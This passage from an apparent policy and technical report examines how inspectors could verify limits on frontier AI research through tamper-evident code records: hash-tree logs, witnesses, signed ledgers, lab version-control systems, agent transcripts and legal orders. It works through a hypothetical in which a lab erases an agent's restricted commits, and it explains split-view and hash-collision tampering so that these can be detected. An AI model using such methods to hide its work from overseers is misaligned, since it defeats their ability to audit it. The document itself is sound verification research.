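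The leaked code did not disappear completely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that a programmer had used AI tools to rewrite it in other programming languages, and that this version remained available. Takedown notices to GitHub also do not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

An exact copy of the code is much better evidence than a rewritten version. A rewritten version can show how the original worked, but its text and hashes are different, so an inspector couldn't use it to prove that a particular line came from Anthropic. npm routinely writes a package's checksum into the projects that install it, so developers who installed version 2.1.88 may still have its checksum. An inspector could use that to confirm that a saved package is the one Anthropic released.

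Even an exact copy of the leaked code lacks commits, author names and earlier versions, because the leak exposed only the files as they were on one day. According to Axios, they revealed dozens of unreleased features, including one that lets the agent keep working while its user is away. An inspector could learn from the files what the company had built, but not whether a person or an agent wrote it. The leak also contained product code, not the code for training experiments, which a lab has no reason to put in a package for customers.

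The takedowns show that a lab has some power over copies of its code that it doesn't hold. As the copyright owner, it can ask a host to remove a leaked copy that contains evidence of restricted research, and the host may do so without knowing that the evidence exists. GitHub has to keep a disabled repository's files at least until any dispute is settled, because users can challenge a copyright notice and GitHub can restore the repository if they succeed. An inspector who acts quickly could ask GitHub for the files instead of searching for a private copy.

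## Records built so that later changes show

A lab will resist giving outsiders full copies of its private code, because they would contain its most valuable secrets. It can share commit hashes much more easily, because nobody can work out the code from a hash. If an outsider receives a hash in March, whatever the lab hands over in June has to match it.

Suppose Keller's force push happened in March, and the lab had agreed to send an inspector the hash of its main branch every Wednesday. That week the inspector receives C's 40-character hash. In June the inspector asks for the commit with that hash. D's hash doesn't match, so the lab has to produce C, which leads to B, or explain why it can't.

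A commit hash covers only one branch, and checking it can be slow. If main has gained a million commits since March, the inspector has to follow a million parent links to confirm that C is still in its history. Linderud (2022) notes this weakness of Git in *Monitoring the kernel.org Transparency Log for a year*. An append-only log avoids this problem by arranging its entries in a hash tree.

### A hash tree with eight entries

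Suppose the lab's server adds a log entry for every push, with the account, time, branch and hashes. On that Wednesday in March the log has six entries, and entry 5 is agent-17's push of C. By June it has eight, and entry 7 is Keller's force push. (A real lab would have far more.)

The server hashes each entry and then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

```
                    root8
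             /                 \
         h1234                 h5678
        /     \               /     \
     h12       h34         h56       h78
    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
   h1  h2    h3  h4      h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Here h5 is the hash of entry 5, h56 is H(h5, h6), and so on. In March, h56 had no neighbour to pair with, so the root was root6 = H(h1234, h56).

The inspector stores the root, the number of entries and the lab's signature on both. With the hash function SHA-256, a root takes up 32 bytes however long the log is. The signature prevents the lab from later denying that it sent this root.

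An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 5, the lab gives the inspector the entry and three hashes, h6, h78 and h1234. The inspector computes h5 from the entry, combines it with h6 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result equals root8, entry 5 is in the log. The inspector has seen only hashes of the other seven entries. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes per proof.

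A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still begins with all the earlier entries in the same order. Between March and June, it consists of h1234, h56 and h78, and the inspector checks two equations:

- H(h1234, h56) = root6, the root stored in March
- H(h1234, H(h56, h78)) = root8, the root received in June

Both use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries haven't changed.

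Suppose the lab deletes entry 5 before June. The later entries move up one place, and the fifth and sixth places together have a new hash, x, instead of h56. If the lab puts x in the proof, the first equation fails. If it uses the old h56, the second fails, because the lab computed the June root from x. To pass both, the lab would need two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to find them. The proof would fail in the same way if the lab changed the account in entry 5 from agent-17 to Keller.

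A failed proof shows that something in the first six entries changed, but not what. The inspector would need another copy of the entries to find out.

### Signed pushes and the Linux kernel's log

In November 2020, kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux kernel, published a log of all pushes to its public repositories since 2013. *Introducing the git transparency log* announced it. According to the documentation, *Gitolite transparency log*, each entry includes the account, the branch, the hashes before and after the push, and the time the server received it. Unlike GitHub's push log, it also lists every commit in between. Monday's entry in such a log would have included B's hash.

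The log is itself a Git repository, and kernel.org invites outsiders to clone it and keep their copies up to date. If an administrator removed an old entry, anyone with a copy would see at their next fetch that the history had diverged.

An administrator could still add a false entry, according to the documentation. Signed pushes reduce this risk. The developer's copy of Git signs a certificate listing the server, repository, branch, old hash, new hash and a one-time number from the server, which prevents anyone from reusing the certificate. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who manages kernel.org, explains in *Signed git pushes* that signed commits aren't enough because anyone can push one to a branch its author never intended. A signed push on Friday would show that somebody with Keller's key deliberately replaced C with D.

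Few kernel developers sign their pushes. Linderud ran an independent monitor of the log and found that it contained all 14,199 commits between versions 5.16 and 5.17. Valid signatures covered only 2,239 of them, or 16%. Linderud cautions that the monitor's code isn't fully trustworthy. Ryabitsev says most public code hosts don't accept signed pushes.

### gittuf

The kernel's server writes its own log, whereas developers write the log in gittuf, a security tool for Git repositories. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes how each push adds a signed entry with the branch, the new commit hash and the previous entry's hash. The log is stored in the repository, and software on each developer's machine checks it when they push or fetch.

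gittuf permits force pushes but keeps a record of them. Keller's would add an entry for D and could add a signed note revoking agent-17's earlier entry. That entry would stay in the log, with C's hash and the agent's signature.

*gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) describes the kind of attack that gittuf is meant to expose. In March 2021 somebody pushed two commits to the PHP programming language's server under the names of two PHP developers. The project traced the problem to the server, not to either developer's account. With gittuf, an intruder on the server could have added a log entry but couldn't have signed it with an authorised key.

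A lab is harder to guard against than an intruder, because it issues the agents' keys and employs the people who hold the other keys. It could have everyone sign a new log from the beginning. An inspector would notice only if they held the hash of an entry from the old log.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues also leave out attacks in which the server keeps serving an old version of the repository, because developers would learn from emails and chats that newer work was missing. An inspector isn't part of those conversations, so the lab would have to send the inspector a dated summary at fixed times, even if nothing had changed.

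### The SLSA source track

SLSA, the standard behind the build levels for provenance, added levels for source code in version 1.2, with requirements for the code host and the organisation using it. According to SLSA's *Source*, from Level 2 the host must block force pushes. It must also record who changed a branch, when, and to which commit, and issue a tamper-resistant statement at the time of the change. If a lab allows force pushes for even a few minutes, it can then claim an unbroken history only from a new commit onward.

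SLSA allows an organisation to remove content for legal or privacy reasons without leaving a public record. The organisation must document the procedure and should log each removal. The host should require an administrator and a second person to approve the removal. An inspector could begin by asking for the log.

The rules also cover only the branches the organisation chooses to protect, and only from the day it adopts the rules. One of SLSA's examples protects main and the release branches but not branches whose names begin with "experimental", so the rules could leave out a lab's exploratory research, as code review does.

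SLSA Level 4 requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change. However, an organisation can permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. An agreement on AI research could adopt the two-person rule but deny AI agents the exemption.

### Public logs for signatures and packages

The open-source project Sigstore runs Rekor, the public log that receives signed build statements. The tool Gitsign also enters the hashes of signed commits there. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the second version costs less to run because it serves the log as static files. This version does not store the signed statements, so users have to keep them elsewhere. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that anyone with a GitHub repository can run a monitor of the log.

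A lab would probably not want to publish who signs its private commits and when, but it could run the same software privately and send only the roots to an inspector.

The team behind Google's programming language Go runs a log of package checksums, based on a design by Cox and Valsorda (2019) in *Proposal*. When a developer downloads a public package version for the first time, the Go software normally compares its checksum with the one in the log. According to The Go Blog, even the package's author can't change a published version without someone noticing. Source Spotter, an independent auditor, has checked since 2020 that the log never gives two checksums for one version, according to its operator in *verifying go reproducible builds* on agwa.name.

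Go's checks run by default, but kernel developers have to turn on signed pushes themselves, which probably explains much of the difference in use. None of these systems charges a fee. Their main drawbacks are the time and storage they require and some loss of flexibility.

| System | Who runs it | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel.org push log | Linux Foundation staff | Developers who sign need a key |
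| gittuf | Developers, on their own machines | 0.7–3.6% more storage, up to 0.6 seconds of checking per push |
| SLSA source track | The organisation and its code host | No force pushes on protected branches |
| Sigstore's log | The Sigstore project | A few seconds' wait per entry |
| Go checksum database | Google's Go team | An automatic check when downloading a new package |

The figures for gittuf come from tests by Yelgundhalli and colleagues on the repositories of Git and Kubernetes.

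### Logs that differ from one reader to the next

A dishonest lab could keep two logs from the start, showing its engineers one with every push and the inspector one without agent-17's pushes. Both would pass every consistency proof, because the existing entries in each log never change. This is called a split-view attack. According to *CTng* (Kong, 2026), Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, is still vulnerable to it.

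The two logs have different roots, so an engineer and the inspector could expose the lab by comparing the roots they hold. The lab's signature on both roots would prove the deception. But the engineer and inspector may never speak to each other, so witnesses can do the comparison for them. As transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains, a witness is an independent organisation that stores the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof with each new one, and countersigns the new root if the proof is correct. Engineers and inspectors then accept only roots with enough countersignatures.

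A post on the developer mailing list for Sigsum, another signature log, describes what happens if dishonest witnesses countersign both versions. If there are four witnesses, one of them dishonest, and each root needs three signatures, the two versions need six. The three honest witnesses sign only one version each and the dishonest one signs both, so the lab gets five signatures and the attack fails. With three witnesses, one dishonest, and two signatures required per root, the lab needs four signatures and can get all four, so the attack can succeed.

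More generally, if m of n witnesses are honest, the lab can get about n − m/2 signatures for each version, so the rule must require more signatures than that. But it can't require more than m, because the dishonest witnesses could then block the log by refusing to sign. Both conditions can hold only if more than two-thirds of the witnesses are honest.

Witnesses also have to be independent. Until its developers fixed the flaw in 2026, a Sigstore software library could count a single compromised log several times towards the required number, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026). An agreement should likewise count all witnesses under one owner as one. Since witnesses see only hashes, even a rival lab could serve as one without learning secrets.

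Receipts are another way to detect a split view. In Laurie's draft standard for Certificate Transparency, a log returns a signed timestamp for each submission, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. A log that can't provide one has violated the standard. If the lab's log issued such receipts, a colleague who had kept the one for Monday's push could give it to the inspector without disclosing any code.

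### Old hashes after Git's move to SHA-256

Git still normally uses the hash function SHA-1, and its developers are moving it to the stronger SHA-256. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they had to construct both together. Nobody has a practical way to find a second file that matches an existing hash, so the inspector's SHA-1 hash from March is still good evidence if the lab committed ordinary code. However, a lab might prepare a harmless file and an incriminating one with the same hash in advance, and later show the inspector only the harmless one. Git detects the known methods of doing this, but the inspector would be safer if they also asked for a SHA-256 hash of the full contents. Converting a repository to SHA-256 gives every commit a new hash, so the lab would have to keep the old version, or a table of old and new hashes that the inspector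 can check against the contents.

Commits with different hashes can contain the same code. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that someone without the signing key can re-encode a commit's signature so that it remains valid but gives the commit a new hash. GitHub marks both versions "Verified" and displays them as separate histories. An inspector who had also stored the hash of the commit's top-level tree could see that the files were identical.

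### A signed ledger of a lab's code

The proposal to apply these methods to AI research comes from nuclear arms control. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) considered how North Korea could declare its nuclear sites without giving the United States a list of targets. They divided the country's map into 151,200 grid points and gave each a place in a hash tree. Each place contains a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that there is none. North Korea would publish only the root of the tree and later reveal the sites one at a time, as negotiations progressed.

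If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates and ask North Korea to prove whether they were in the declaration. If they weren't, a special inspection would follow. Philippe and colleagues also suggest signing a new declaration at regular intervals, each including the hash of the previous one, which would bind the country to its whole series of declarations.

Their paper doesn't discuss software. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites it in one sentence of a longer catalogue of verification methods, suggesting that high-risk organisations could keep a signed ledger of their code for later audit. Scher doesn't give a design, but the hypothetical lab could build one from existing parts:

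1. At each push, the server adds an entry with the account, the time, the branch, the hashes of all new commits and a random number.
2. Every hour, the server sends the inspector and the witnesses a signed root that includes the hash of the previous one.
3. The lab keeps the entries and the commits.
4. During an audit, the inspector chooses entries and the lab opens them, revealing the account and time first and the code only if needed.

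The random number stops the inspector from confirming a guess about an entry's contents by checking it against the entry's hash. A year of hourly roots would take about one megabyte. The audit could choose entries fairly by using public random numbers, which UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests for selecting missile silos to inspect.

With this ledger, Keller could still remove B from main on Friday, but the lab would have been bound to Monday's entry within an hour of the push. If auditors selected that entry, the lab would have to produce B or admit that it no longer had it, so the agreement would have to require the lab to keep every commit in the ledger.

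Like the host's logs, the ledger would attribute the agent's work to Keller if the agent pushed with her key. More advanced cryptography wouldn't solve this. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that hidden records obey a rule without revealing the records. A lab could perhaps use such proofs to show that no agent account had pushed to a certain repository, but not that no agent had written the code.

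A hash also can't show whether code was left out of the ledger. North Korea's tree has a place for every point on the map, so an inspector can ask about any location. Code has no such map, so an agent working on a server outside the ledger leaves no gap in its records. The lab could partly address this by requiring a ledger entry for the code behind every numbered job on its training cluster. A job without an entry would then stand out, but only on computers the inspector knew about. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

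## Who holds these records at frontier AI labs

A signed ledger helps only if the lab sets it up before the research begins. Otherwise the inspector depends on whatever records the lab's ordinary systems keep, and the value of each record depends on who could have changed or deleted it. As with the host's logs, the lab's management may still be able to change or delete a record that Keller can't edit.

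### Four grades of independence

The records can be sorted by how much power the lab has over them, starting with the most:

1. Run by the lab. Its staff control the machines and can change or delete anything on them.
2. Hosted by a vendor but administered by the lab. Another company runs the machines, but the lab's administrators can delete records or shorten their retention period in the settings.
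3. Held by a vendor beyond the lab's power to delete. The vendor may still delete the record on its own schedule.
4. Public. Anyone can copy the record, so the lab can't be sure of removing every copy.

The table gives an example of each kind of record in each grade. A dash means that there is no common example.

| Record | Run by the lab | Hosted by a vendor, administered by the lab | Held by a vendor, beyond the lab's power to delete | Public |
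|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Repository on the lab's server | Private repository on GitHub | Single dropped commits on GitHub | Software Heritage |
| Push records | Enterprise Server's push log | Events streamed to the lab's cloud storage | GitHub's cloud audit log | GH Archive |
| Code reviews | The lab's own review tool | Comments on GitHub | Single pull requests on GitHub | Reviews of public code |
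| Build records | The lab's build servers | GitHub Actions runs | Audit entry for a deleted run | Sigstore's log |
| Packages and images | Registry on the lab's server | Private registry at a cloud company | – | npm, PyPI |
| Training runs | Tracker on the lab's server | Tracker in its vendor's cloud | Cloud company's billing records | – |
| Backups | The lab's own disks | Ordinary cloud storage | Cloud storage locked in compliance mode | – |
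| Agent transcripts | Sessions of the lab's own agents | Copilot sessions streamed to the lab's storage | Another AI company's logs of its own model | – |

An inspector would most like to find private work in vendor records that the lab can't delete, but many of these records contain little detail. A cloud company's bill, for example, shows that the lab rented 500 processors on Sunday night, but not which program ran on them. Also, although the lab can't purge a single dropped commit or pull request from GitHub's cloud service, it can delete the whole private repository. GitHub's audit log would then show the deletion for 180 days.

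Vendors aren't always neutral. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Google has invested in Anthropic. A vendor's records are still better evidence than the lab's own, because falsifying them would require both the vendor and the lab to cooperate.

### Anthropic's Scion and Antique

In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) described how it had moved its main repository, a monorepo holding the whole company's code, from Git to Scion, a version control system it built itself. In the same five months Anthropic built Antique, a code review tool, and a system for managing access to the code.

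Anthropic's stated reason is scale. It merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, as its AI model Claude wrote more and more of the code. The September figure seems to be a peak and not an average, since the highest total in the company's chart of daily merges is 30,401, on 9 September (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*).

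Anthropic also writes that Claude can "autonomously iterate on research loops". The hypothetical agreement would forbid this kind of work, but no such agreement binds Anthropic, which describes the work openly.

Git was a poor fit for a repository this large because each full clone contains the complete history. According to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026), the history of the main branch takes up almost 100 gigabytes, and the test servers check out the code about 25 million times a day. Anthropic at one point ran several hundred internal mirrors to handle the load.

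Scion is designed for users who are always connected to the server. The server itself makes commits, performs rebases and looks up who last changed a line, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic Scion* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. When asked about working offline, a Scion engineer replied that Claude was "by far the heaviest user" and always online.

Anthropic wrote Scion, but another company probably stores its data. Newman points out that Anthropic's post repeatedly mentions Spanner, Google's database service, and infers that the files are probably in Google's cloud storage too. If so, Google hosts Scion's records and Anthropic administers them.

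That would give an inspector one small advantage. Google Cloud logs administrative actions, such as deleting a database, and keeps the entries for 400 days in a log that customers can't change or delete. But hiding B would require removing only a few rows, and this log doesn't cover changes to rows.

### OpenAI's Pando and Pierre

OpenAI had a similar problem but decided to keep Git. In November, OpenAI (2026) described Pando, a new server system for its monorepo that works with ordinary Git programs, and also gave growing demand as the reason for the change. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI Pando* (2026) reports that from late 2025 the old system had become slow and merges had failed, and that its reliability at one point fell below 90%. One engineer designed Pando and a team of AI agents wrote it. It went from design to live use in ten weeks and has handled live traffic since April 2026.

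All development in OpenAI's monorepo now goes through Pando, which sends out about a petabyte of Git data a day. The median push takes nearly 80% less time than before, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026).

Part of the design of Pando, OpenAI's Git backend, could help an inspector. When a developer pushes, Git bundles the new objects into a packfile. Pando stores each packfile unchanged in shared storage and sends that same file to other users. A separate database records where each branch points and which commits each packfile contains, according to OpenNET's *Компания OpenAI представила Pando, высокопроизводительный бэкенд для Git* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

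If the hypothetical lab used such a system, Monday's push would arrive as one packfile containing A, B and C. On Friday, Keller's force push would add a second packfile with D and change the database entry for main. Monday's packfile would stay unchanged until a cleanup replaced or deleted it. The inspector could find B's hash in the database's list of contents, a list that GitHub's push log doesn't provide. An administrator could still delete the packfile and its database entry.

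Pando is faster because it keeps a consistent sequence of events for each branch rather than one for the whole repository, so pushes to different branches don't have to wait for each other. This doesn't affect Keller's push, because everything happened on main. But an inspector who asked what all the branches looked like at 18:00 on Friday might not get an exact answer. An append-only log needs its entries in one order, so the server would have to collect the pushes and arrange them in batches afterwards.

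GitHub may have an older copy of some of OpenAI's code. *OpenAI Is Developing an Internal Alternative to Microsoft’s GitHub* (Palazzolo and Holmes, March 2026), which cites a person with knowledge of the project, suggests that OpenAI's engineers were using GitHub at the time. It does not suggest that the whole monorepo was there.

Two days after describing Pando, OpenAI announced that it would buy the Pierre Computer Company. Pierre's main product, Code Storage, is a Git hosting service that other companies build into their applications, according to Pierre's *Introducing Code.Storage* (2025). The service is "white-label", so an application's users see the application's brand and may not know that Pierre stores their code. An inspector tracing a repository would have to ask the application's maker who hosts it.

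The purchase needs regulatory approval, and the two companies will operate separately until it closes, according to OpenAI (2026). Afterwards, Code Storage will stay open to customers while OpenAI adds Code Storage's features to Codex, its coding agent. When OpenAI bought the experiment tracker Neptune, by contrast, Neptune's hosted service closed. In both cases, a frontier lab acquires an independent custodian of records. Another AI company that used Code Storage would then have its records at a competitor, and OpenAI's own use of the service would no longer give an inspector a copy held outside the company.

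### Google, Meta and the companies that have disclosed less

Google and Meta built their systems long before AI agents wrote much code. Google took more than four years to move its monorepo from Perforce, a commercial product, to its own system, Piper, according to Newman. In 2016 the Google engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg wrote that Piper logged who read a file as well as who changed it. If somebody committed a confidential file by mistake, administrators could purge it and check the log for who had already opened it. An inspector could use the same log to find colleagues who had read B.

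Potvin and Levenberg also described the cloud workspaces where most Google developers edited code. The workspaces saved a snapshot each time a file changed, so Google's servers could have a copy of a program before anyone committed it. If Google still works this way and its AI researchers use the same workspaces, the snapshots could include code for experiments that was never committed.

Meta (2022) wrote that its source control system, Sapling, stores developers' "in-progress code" as well as the history of all code, and supplies code to the build and test servers. Meta has published the code of Sapling's server, Mononoke, so an inspector could study in advance what it can record, though Meta's internal version may differ. Scion and Pando are not public, so an inspector would need the companies' help to find out what they log.

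For the other large developers there is little to go on:

| Company | System for its main code | Compatible with Git hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Scion, built in-house | Different storage format |
| OpenAI | Pando, built in-house | Yes |
| Google | Piper, built in-house | Different system |
| Meta | Sapling and Mononoke, built in-house | Different storage format |
| Microsoft | Not publicly known for its AI models | Unknown |
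| xAI | Not publicly known | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | Not publicly known for their AI models | Unknown |

Microsoft owns GitHub, so if its AI researchers use GitHub's cloud service, GitHub's records of their work lack the independence they would have for another lab. Huawei, which trains its own models and sells the code host CodeArts Repo, could be in the same position. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish some of their code, so public archives have copies of that part, but the published code doesn't show where they keep the rest.

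### When a vendor's copy ends

A lab that moves its code to its own server stops adding to the old host's records. If Keller's force push happened before the move, the old host may still have C and the pull request about it, but if it happened afterwards, only the lab has them. The old host's records also keep expiring, and the lab has ordinary reasons to delete the old repository, such as saving money and leaving fewer copies that could be stolen.

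Moving a repository to a new server can drop commits. A clone, including one made as a backup, omits unreachable commits, so if the lab moves the repository by cloning it, those commits stay on the old server. If the lab then wipes that server, it loses them without anyone having decided to delete them. An inspector should ask how the lab copied the repository and what happened to the old server.

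In Anthropic's chart, Antique's change requests first appear in late May 2026, overtake pull requests in mid-June and have almost replaced them by mid-July. The company used both for about seven weeks, so an inspector interested in June would need records from two review systems. The chart alone doesn't establish who hosted the old reviews, because hosts other than GitHub also use the term "pull request".

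If an outside company had a copy that ended in May, the copy would also include only a small share of the year's changes, even though it covered nearly half the calendar year. Anthropic's merges per weekday rose from about 1,000 in January to about 3,000 in late May, for a total of very roughly 200,000. At September's peak rate, Anthropic would merge that many in a week.

### Fewer stray copies, but a server that sees more

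A system like Scion makes accidental copies, such as the colleague's clone from Monday, less likely. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) describes the design as giving up offline independence to keep less data on local machines. The colleague's laptop would have the files they were working on but probably not the full history.

Anthropic also no longer needs several hundred mirrors. Any of them might have kept a dropped commit until its next cleanup, and Keller would have had trouble reaching them all. But the mirrors were internal, so they offered much less protection against a decision by management. Losing the copies on employees' own machines matters more to an inspector, since management can't be sure of finding every one.

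A central server can make up for some of this by recording more than a Git host, which receives only what developers push. Scion's server makes the commits and rebases itself, so a server like it would have had B on Sunday, a day before agent-17's push. If Keller later removed B in a rebase, the server would have the old and new versions at that moment and could log them with Keller's account name.

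The server can also log when someone reads the code. Willison compares Scion to Subversion, the centralised system at issue in Waymo v. Uber. At 500 bytes an entry, logging all 25 million daily checkouts would take 12.5 gigabytes a day, or less than five terabytes a year. The log would be tiny compared with the over 600 petabytes of daily Git traffic that Anthropic estimates those checkouts would have generated if each had fetched everything.

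A central server could log these events, but an inspector would have to ask each lab what its server logs and how long it keeps the logs. An agreement could require the lab to record every commit and rebase, but this would be hard to enforce with Git because developers do so much of this work on their own machines.

Anthropic's access system must identify the account behind each request, so it could separate Claude's work from people's if the two use different accounts. But if Claude makes most of the changes, a list of its commits won't narrow the search much. The inspector would need to know which commits belonged to restricted research and how much a person had directed the work.

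### Whether old commit hashes still work

An inspector may have received C's hash before the lab changed systems. If the lab moved to a server like Pando and copied C there, the hash still identifies C, because Pando uses Git's object format.

In *An outsider’s perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer, an engineer who works on source control at the data company Databricks, writes that Scion, like Mononoke, stores commits as changesets, which list only what changed, instead of using Git's trees. After a former Meta engineer complained that Scion owed much to Mononoke, Anthropic added a footnote crediting Mononoke and its data model.

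An identifier computed from a changeset would differ from the Git hash even if the code were identical. The simplest solution is for the lab to keep the old Git repository as a read-only archive. It could also keep a table that matches old hashes to new identifiers. Mononoke's published code includes tables of this kind, so this is practical, but the inspector would have to trust whoever filled in the table.

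The inspector could test an entry in the table by rebuilding the Git commit:

1. The lab exports the files, author, committer, dates and message that belong to the new changeset.
2. The inspector arranges the files into a Git tree, adds the old hash of the parent commit and computes the commit's hash.
3. If the result is C's hash, the changeset has preserved exactly what C contained.

The test fails if the conversion lost even a small detail, such as a time zone or a signature, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the lab had altered anything. The lab should try the test on a large sample before it shuts down the old server, while it can still correct the conversion.

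For commits made after the move, the inspector would need hashes from the new system. A lab that had been sending the hash of its main branch every Wednesday could send the last Git commit's identifiers in both systems, so that the two series join without a gap.

### Transcripts of the lab's own agents

An agent's transcript, like Copilot's session records, can show who planned the work. When an ordinary software company uses Claude or Codex, the prompts and replies pass through Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers. That outside provider may keep a copy that the customer can't edit, though it may expire within weeks.

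A frontier lab using its own model has no such outsider, because every instruction from Keller and every tool call by agent-17 passes through the lab's own machines. The lab may have the full text of B in a transcript even if the code host never received B, and the lab can decide alone whether to keep that transcript. An outside company would have another copy only if the lab's staff used that company's agent or sent it the session records.

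Labs have their own reasons to keep these transcripts, such as finding out why an agent failed or training the next model. Axios reports that the leaked Claude Code source includes an unreleased feature that lets Claude review its latest session and carry lessons into later ones. Privacy and security are reasons to delete the transcripts, which may contain passwords or unpublished results. Storage cost is another, because an agent that works all night produces a great deal of text.

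A transcript is more useful if it is linked to the commit. In its announcement of the Pierre purchase, OpenAI said it aims for Codex to link the code a company releases with the decisions of the people who work there. If a lab recorded such links for its own code, an inspector could go from B to Keller's instructions in one step. If the lab deleted the transcript but not the link, the inspector would still know that a session had existed.

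The lab could also put a hash of each transcript in the signed ledger when the agent pushes its work. Management could still delete the transcript later but couldn't replace it with a version in which Keller, not the agent, had planned the experiments, because the new text wouldn't match the hash.

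## Legal and treaty powers to preserve and obtain the records

A lab that keeps its agents' transcripts on its own machines can delete them unless a law or agreement forbids it. An inspector therefore needs the legal power to make the custodian keep a record unchanged (a preservation order) and hand it over (a production order). The preservation order has to come first because the shortest-lived records are usually gone before production is complete.

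Suppose a whistleblower tells the inspector on Sunday, two days after Keller's force push. If the lab uses GitHub's cloud service, the Git event for agent-17's push expires the next day. GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* ask investigators to allow at least two weeks for a response, and the EU's new ten-day deadline for producing evidence would also be too late. A preservation order can be much faster because the custodian keeps the record without disclosing it, so the dispute over who may read it can wait.

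If the whistleblower waits until Tuesday, no order can recover Monday's event. The inspector could still preserve Friday's event, and perhaps C itself if GitHub has it stored.

### US preservation requests

GitHub, GitLab and Weights & Biases are American companies, so US law largely determines what an inspector could get from them. The main statute, the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986, lets a US government agency require a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve its records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. The request covers only records that already exist, so an inspector couldn't use it to make GitHub keep next month's pushes.

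GitHub and GitLab offer to preserve records only for official criminal investigations, but the SCA's preservation duty covers requests from any "governmental entity" seeking a court order or other legal process. A US agency checking compliance with limits on AI research could therefore argue that the hosts must preserve records for it too. According to GitLab's *Guidelines for Law Enforcement Requests*, the company deletes the preserved copy unless the agency renews the request or serves legal process in time.

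GitHub asks investigators to name the repository and describe the types of records they want. An inspector should ask specifically for the week's push records and for commit C by its hash, since a plain clone of the repository wouldn't include C.

The lab may also learn of a request made to its vendor. GitHub's policy is to tell account owners about pending requests, and GitLab gives them at least seven days' notice before it hands anything over, unless a court forbids the notice. A lab that receives such a notice can't alter or delete the vendor's preserved copy, but it can delete whatever is on its own servers. The inspector should therefore serve the lab and the vendor on the same day.

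### What each kind of legal process obtains

Under the SCA, investigators need stronger justification for more revealing records. GitHub applies the rules as follows:

| Legal process | What the investigator must show | What GitHub hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A connection to an official civil or criminal investigation | The owner's name, email and billing details, and some network addresses |
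| Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Access logs and repository settings |
| Search warrant | Probable cause | Private source code, discussions and contribution records |
| Owner's written consent | Proof of the owner's identity | Private account information |

GitHub still required a warrant for private content in 2026, according to its *User information*. A prosecutor would therefore need one for B's code and the discussion in pull request 212. The record of Keller's push could count as either an access log or a contribution record, so a careful prosecutor would seek a warrant for it too.

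A company suing the lab can't get a warrant, and it can't use a civil subpoena to get the code from GitHub. The SCA forbids companies that offer storage or communication services to the public from disclosing what their customers store, and its exceptions don't include civil subpoenas. The company has to demand the code from the lab instead. As a party to the lawsuit, the lab must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", which includes files it can download from its own GitHub account. A judge can penalise the lab for refusing or for destroying evidence.

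Like that company, an inspector with no criminal powers would depend on the lab to download everything relevant. However, the SCA lets a provider disclose a customer's files if the customer consents. An agreement could require every lab to sign a consent form on joining and treat withdrawing consent as a violation. The inspector could then get records directly from the vendor, without the lab handling them first.

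These rules matter less for code that a lab keeps on its own server. The SCA's ban on disclosure doesn't apply there, since the lab doesn't offer the server to the public. A US agency with ordinary subpoena powers could demand the records from the lab directly. GitLab has no access to servers that customers run themselves, so it couldn't supply the records. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their main code in systems they built, so an order to a code host wouldn't produce most of their recent work.

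### Orders that cross borders

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control even if it is stored abroad, so a lab can't put its records beyond a US warrant by choosing a data centre in Ireland. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American providers. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements.

They cover only serious crime, and the foreign authority may not target a US person, which includes companies incorporated in the United States. British police could therefore use the agreement to get a British lab's code from GitHub, but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

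The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. It covers providers that offer services in the EU, wherever they store the data. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) describes the two orders the regulation created. A European Preservation Order requires a provider to keep specified data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. A European Production Order requires it to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

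A prosecutor can issue a preservation order without a judge, but an order to produce content needs one. Both orders are available only in criminal cases. To order the production of content, the offence must also be punishable by at least three years in prison or be on a short list, mainly of attacks on computer systems.

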